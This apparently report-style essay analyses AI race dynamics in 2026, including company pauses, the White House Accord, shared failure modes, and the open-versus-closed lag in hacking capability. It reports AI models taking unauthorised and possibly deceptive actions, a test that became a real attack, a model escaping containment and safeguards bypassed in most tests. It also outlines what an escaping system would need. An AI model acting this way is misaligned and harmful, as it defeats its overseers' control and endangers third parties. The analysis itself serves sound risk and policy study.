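By the middle of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. Still, the change is what one would expect from the race models, since promising to stop regardless of what rivals do puts a developer at the most competitive disadvantage.

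Within weeks, however, two of the four had paused some of their work. In July, one of OpenAI's safety tests turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed three break-ins during its own tests. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It was also adding monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal policy had committed OpenAI to pausing once a model reached a certain threshold, so at least one such commitment still had some effect.

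Anthropic paused training in some environments while it improved its monitoring, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". More than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already asked the US government to help build one, Fortune (2026) reported in September. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

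OpenAI paused some training again in late September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In November, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training to January for safety reasons, as Liu reported in December. Amodei also proposed a speed limit on using AI to improve itself.

These pauses are hard to reconcile with the simplest race models, because each company gave up time that its rivals could use. According to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, OpenAI paused while investors were complaining that its revenue was growing too slowly. But outsiders can't check whether the new safeguards work, and some suspected that OpenAI was using safety to explain away disappointing training runs. The pauses were also short. At Gan's assumed learning rate, a two-week delay would lower the hazard at each later level of capability by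 about 4%, and a two-month delay by about 16%. The two companies already had the best grades in the Safety Index, so the pauses probably lowered p for the developers whose p was already lowest.

### What the White House Accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised to set up internal controls on its models and a team to check that they work, appoint an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It contains no penalties, no duty to publish the audits and no limit on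 the speed of development.

In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies work harder on safety. If every company raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%.

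The accord also leaves out many of the developers that matter most. Meta and xAI, which have poor safety grades, signed it, but Mistral, the Chinese developers and the people who modify open-weight models did not. Extending the accord to cover the speed of development would be difficult even among the signatories, because an agreement between competitors to slow down raises questions under competition law. Some critics also warn that government limits on AI development would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

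### When developers fail together

Developers' risks can also be linked without competition, because a shared flaw can make them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose that ten developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. If a single shared flaw accounts for all of the risk, they all fail together, and the chance is 5%.

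Most real cases would lie between these. The middle column below assumes that half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes.

| Developers, each at 5% | Independent failures | Half of the risk shared | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 24% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 5% |

The shared part of the hazard counts only once, while the rest grows with the number of developers. Sharing half of the risk therefore lowers the total risk noticeably with ten developers but hardly at all with a hundred.

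Several trends make developers more likely to share flaws. Many of them start from the same few open-weight models, and distillation can pass on a stronger model's attitudes to harm, as Tang and Yen found. Followers also borrow published safety methods and tests, so they are likely to miss the same problems. Everyone who downloads a model without its provider's filters starts with the same gap in protection.

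Even companies that build their own models may fail in similar ways. Liu reports that in early August the UK's AI Security Institute described the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI taking unauthorised actions on the internet, some of them possibly deceptive. The similarity could come from a common weakness in how the companies train their models, or from both models going through the same kind of test.

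A shared flaw matters most after an open release. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a released model has a hidden dangerous tendency. If it does, each person running it has a 1% chance a year of setting off a catastrophe. Each user's average risk is then 0.05% a year. Treating 2,000 users as independent gives a 63% chance of catastrophe in a year, but the true figure is about 5%, because there is a 95% chance that the model has no such tendency. Each new model family could have its own hidden flaw, though, so the number of different models matters as well as the number of users.

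Shared flaws make a catastrophe less likely if a single failure is enough to cause one, but they also put more systems at risk at once. Suppose the world could survive four failures in a year but not five. Ten independent developers, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given year, would cause a catastrophe about once in 16,000 years. If a shared flaw made all ten fail together, the chance would be 5% a year.

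Shared flaws are a particular problem for the view that leading developers can protect everyone else. If the leaders' models have the same flaw as a careless developer's, defences that rely on those models could fail just when people need them.

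## How long the leaders' head start is, and whether it can be lengthened

Leading developers can use their models to protect everyone else only while those models are ahead. Researchers measure this head start, or lag, as the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. Most estimates are between three and ten months, which is little time to repair the world's software or solve a problem in alignment.

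### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a general index of ability. For each day of the period it studies, it finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and Epoch AI averages the lags over all the days. It also has a separate index for cyber skills, which Barry uses in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* to compare Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on that index, with earlier closed models.

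For its mid-2026 comparison, the UK institute AISI tested models' hacking ability directly, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. Eighteen tasks suit people with a technical background but little experience in security, and eight usually take an expert with more than ten years of security experience. AISI also ran each model about ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and compared release dates.

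*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's page of research on the subject, also includes a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture and a finding about models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. The table gives the main estimates and two more from a set of 17 benchmarks.

| Comparison | Date of the estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index | October 2025 | 3 months |
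| General index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | August 2025 | A year or less |

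The last row describes a later stage, when a capability spreads from organisations with a rack of data-centre chips to people with a good home computer.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag uses a generous definition of catching up. Because benchmark scores are noisy, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the results, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that is probably a little worse can therefore still count as level. If the open model had to have the higher score, the lag would be six months. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of about seven months, since the best open models were 8 points behind on average and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September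 2024.

The measured lag depends even more on the choice of benchmarks. For each of the 17 benchmarks in the table, researchers measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The lag was about twice as long on the private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, as on the public ones, probably because developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests.

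The estimate of the lag from private benchmarks may be a little too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse. But even private benchmarks resemble the tasks that developers train on, so the lag in everyday work could be longer than this estimate.

The measured lead also depends on the type of task. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's 70 short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In the simulated network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network it did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that had not been at the frontier even at release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer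 simulated networks than tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

The joint UK–US test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how wide the gap can be on hard tasks, though it didn't estimate the lag in months. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 recent browser flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest closed models managed it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In AISI's simulated network, which has no active defenders, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network without help. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the testers to a small selection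 of tests.

Zhipu's own figures for GLM-5.3 suggest almost no lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models it was compared with. It trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws. A developer that reports its own results on public tests is likely to make its model look good, so the index's figure of six to seven months is a better guide to the lag.

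The trend is uncertain for the same reasons. On both public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, but AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Both findings could be true, though a change of method could also easily produce a difference of a month or two.

### What release dates hide

Epoch AI points out that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, but gave only selected organisations access to it. An index of released models can leave out such models, so the gap between the best closed and open models may be wider than measured.

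Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in September. The lag measured from release is five months, but the company's real lead is eight. The three extra months help the company's own safety researchers, but not a hospital that has to wait until April to use the model. The company may also already be using a misaligned model internally during those months.

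All these figures also cover only capabilities that open models have already matched, so they don't show how long open models will take to match the newest ones. AISI says that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Why hacking is an imperfect guide

Researchers can measure the lag in hacking ability fairly well because they can check whether an attack worked. Hacking also matters for misalignment, since a system trying to escape its developer's control would probably have to break into other computers. But it would also need other abilities, such as following a plan for weeks, hiding its actions and getting money or computing power. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its tests. When a model stalled in the simulated network, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill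 or the ability to keep a long task going. Only trouble with long tasks would be much evidence of how well it could pursue a hidden goal.

Downloading a model also doesn't give someone the original developer's chips. An AI that can do AI research is much more useful to a company with a million chips than to someone with ten, because research involves many experiments. If the most dangerous systems are those that can improve themselves, the lag before a careless actor can build one could be longer than the hacking tests imply. It could also be shorter if methods from a leading company's automated research leak.

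The lag shows roughly when many more actors will be able to run a model of a certain strength, but not how likely that model is to be misaligned. That depends on how its developer trained it and on what its new owners do to it.

### What defenders have done with the time

Early access to strong closed models has let software makers find and fix many flaws. Mozilla, quoted in Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, says an earlier Claude model led it to fix 22 security flaws in one Firefox release, and an early version of Mythos Preview led it to fix 271 in a later one. Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", after years in which they could at best hope to make attacks expensive.

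*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Within about five months, an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple methods got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but British and American government testers also found weak safeguards on earlier open models.

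Fixes then have to reach everyone who uses the software. For example, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to check the code of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before site owners could update. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left open, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

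The PHP case supports the view that leaders can protect everyone else, since people using closed models found the flaws first and the fixes came before widespread attacks. But the case covers only the first few days, and site owners can't treat every flaw as an emergency. Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the number of reported flaws is rising exponentially. He reads reports of overworked security teams as a sign that "the system" is working, though he expects the high volume of reported flaws to last a long time.

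A published fix can also help attackers, because it reveals a flaw that remains in every copy not yet updated. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3, using only information available when each version of Firefox came out. The model produced working attacks on all six versions that Mozilla released between mid-September and late October. Each attack cost about $1,000 and took between 12 and 48 hours, and no provider's safeguards interfered. Setting up the experiments cost over $100,000, which is an obstacle for an amateur. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack.

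A lag of several months gives defenders time to look for flaws, but once they publish a fix they may have less than two days to get it onto people's computers. Firefox and Chrome already update every week. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to update faster and to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. A browser company can do that, but a power station operator that installs updates every three months could use up most of a four-month lag waiting for its next maintenance window.

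Fixing software hinders misaligned systems as well as criminals, but a misaligned system might also gain power by persuading people or by using the access its owner gave it. Society has more time to prepare for those dangers only if people anticipate them before any model has the capability. Such foresight can make Toner's adaptation buffer longer than the lag.

The head start also gives alignment researchers time to lower p. At the learning rate Gan assumes, four months of safety research cut a developer's hazard at a fixed level of capability by about 29%, and ten months cut it by about 57%. Neither reduction would offset an open release that multiplied N a hundredfold.

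### Slowing the followers

Governments and companies can try to lengthen the head start by making it harder for followers to catch up. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come from. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result.

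Making up a twentyfold shortage of computing through better algorithms alone would take about 16 months at the tenfold yearly gain that Epoch AI considers most likely. The measured lags are shorter, perhaps because Chinese developers also distill American models and learn from published research, or because their benchmark scores overstate their models' abilities. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that the performance gap may not have narrowed at all.

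Chip controls can also encourage open releases. According to Cheung and Wang, publishing weights partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power, because developers around the world then improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. A company without enough chips to serve many customers also loses less by letting them run the model themselves. So the controls may delay a dangerous capability while making it more likely that the developer who eventually builds it will publish the model's weights.

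Closed developers can also try to stop others from distilling their models, for example by closing suspicious accounts. If the cost of a given capability falls 15-fold a year, the central estimate from earlier, a follower that cuts its costs threefold through distillation gains about five months. A tenfold saving, the most that Epoch AI considers likely, gains it about ten. Blocking distillation completely could therefore roughly double the lag for a follower with a fixed budget. In practice some copying would continue, and a follower could spend more on computing instead.

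Theft can erase a head start of any length, because whoever steals the weights of a leading model has no lag. Security matters more the longer the lag is, since thieves have more time to succeed. Suppose that thieves steal and publish a leading model at a constant average rate of once every two years (an invented figure). With a lag of six months, the average head start would be about 5.3 months, barely shorter than without theft. With a lag of two years, theft would cut the average to about 15 months. Any plan that relies on a long head start therefore needs much better security than companies need today.

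### Rules on publishing weights

The most direct way to lengthen the lag is to prevent or delay the publication of strong models. No American law provides for this. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was to take effect. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks doesn't appear to cover open ones. The White House Accord doesn't help much either, since no Chinese developer signed it.

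China could do more, because its government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, but it has so far chosen not to. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials didn't see Kimi K3 or its predecessors as an unacceptable risk. In July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called both for openness and for keeping AI secure and controllable, and Webster argues that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. He thinks officials are more likely to change their minds because of cyberattacks on Chinese interests than because of political dissent, which they already monitor closely.

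Chinese lawyers have proposed a compromise that Cheung and Wang call tiered governance. In the version Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May, developers would only have to register basic models with the authorities. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish models that bear on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. None of this was law by August, though the Ministry of Commerce had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

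In October two Chinese ministries published draft export controls on AI. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies and requires companies to register certain exports in advance until the final list is ready. It would prohibit malicious-code generation and restrict the discovery of software flaws. Large releases continued, however. In late November People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) praised Moonshot's publication of the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world. Such praise from a Communist Party newspaper suggests that Beijing still sees open models mainly as a success.

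Rules like these would affect misaligned AI only indirectly, because the proposals mostly sort models by what a malicious user could do with them. A model with hidden goals but modest hacking skills could pass, even if it would be dangerous if thousands of people had it. DeepSeek's own policy does list loss of control as a separate risk.

One country's rule also lengthens the lag only until the next open developer catches up. Suppose three companies in different countries publish their weights and trail the leaders by six, eight and fourteen months. Stopping the first company from publishing adds two months to the lag, and stopping the first two adds eight. To lengthen the lag further, a rule has to bind everyone who is close behind.

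Developers can also delay releases voluntarily. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. The delay added at most about a tenth to a lag of four months or more. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register before using their strongest models for security work.

### Limits on computing power

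An international agreement could try to limit the number of capable developers by capping the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Computing power is easier to monitor than ideas or files. Only a few companies make the advanced chips, so inspectors could record the chips as they leave the factory and check what large data centres use them for. A training run on 100,000 of today's chips draws more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

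Such an agreement weakens over time because the same capability needs less and less computing power. At Epoch AI's central estimate, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. In an invented example, inspectors account for 99% of the world's 10 million AI chips, and the missing 100,000 are just enough for one dangerous run. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year and the inspectors still find 99%, then two years later 400,000 chips are missing, enough for 400 runs at once at 1,000 chips each.

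The agreement could lower its limit every year to keep up, but it would then cover more and more people. Inspectors might start by checking a few dozen huge data centres and end up checking universities and ordinary companies, much as Toner's inspectors eventually have to watch anyone with a plot of land.

How quickly this happens depends on how much small developers gain from better algorithms, which is unsettled. If the computing a capability needs falls tenfold a year, it falls a hundredfold in two years. At 1.5-fold a year, the rate suggested by Gundlach and colleagues' work on small models, the same fall would take about 11 years. Even two years is at least twice as long as any measured lag in the table, so an agreement could be worth having to buy time, even if it couldn't last.

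An agreement that also slowed research on algorithms would last longer, since software accounts for most of the fall in cost. But inspectors can't track new ideas the way they can count chips. Countries would also have to agree before they were confident that a rival would comply, and some believe that they are behind and that an agreement would keep them there.

### What happened with nuclear weapons

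In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that an American president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. Four countries had nuclear weapons in 1963 and nine have them today, an increase of about 1.3% a year. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

People who favour limits on AI can reasonably take some encouragement from the history of nuclear weapons. Many more countries could have built a bomb than did, and deliberate policy was part of the reason. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, most states promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for help with nuclear power. The United States also protected allies who might otherwise have wanted their own bombs.

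But the spread of nuclear weapons that Kennedy feared was slower than the estimated spread of AI. Reaching 25 nuclear states by 1975 would have meant growth of under 17% a year, while the earlier estimate for developers who train their own capable models is at least 60%. Nuclear weapons have also stayed hard to build because plutonium and enriched uranium haven't become much easier to make, whereas the computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year.

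A finished nuclear bomb can't be copied by downloading it. If a state could have published a bomb that anyone with a suitable machine could reproduce, the treaty would have failed the first time one did. A country that later changed its mind couldn't have taken the copies back, whereas South Africa could dismantle its bombs.

Restricting AI models also costs far more than restricting nuclear weapons, because few companies wanted to sell nuclear weapons, while AI models make money and do useful work. Finally, someone has to decide to use a nuclear weapon, whereas a misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe that none of its owners wanted, so the fear of retaliation would do much less to prevent one.

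### The case against restriction

Restrictions could keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. The formula for aggregate hazard counts only misaligned deployments, so it leaves out the danger that those few would use obedient systems to dominate everyone else. A world with three developers and a low aggregate hazard might still be bad if nobody could check what they were doing. Restrictions also leave other countries dependent on foreign suppliers. Cheung and Wang explain that Beijing values open weights partly because a foreign company can cut off access to a closed model at any time. Many smaller countries could make the same argument.

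AISI says open models also benefit users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own needs and rely on it not to change. Open models help some kinds of safety research, and DeepSeek argues that they let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour, according to ChinaTechNews. They can also be much cheaper. One run through AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

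Defenders can benefit too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when one of OpenAI's tests turned into a real attack on Hugging Face's systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right, since most organisations don't have the skilled engineers of an AI company like Hugging Face.

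Enforcement is another weakness of a ban on publishing models, particularly if the most careful developers are the ones who obey. Suppose ten companies publish their models. Eight of them each add a hazard of 1% a year, and two careless ones each add 5%. A ban that stops only the eight careful companies removes 80% of the open developers, and most of the useful models with them, but cuts the total hazard by only 44%, from 18% a year to 10%.

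These objections are strongest against a permanent ban. If a developer had to wait six months before publishing a model, users would still get the benefits, just later, and the leading companies would keep their advantage for a limited time. The delay would also roughly double the head start in most of the measured cases. It would be worthwhile only if defenders used the extra months, and, unlike a browser company, many hospitals and power grid operators haven't yet shown that they can.
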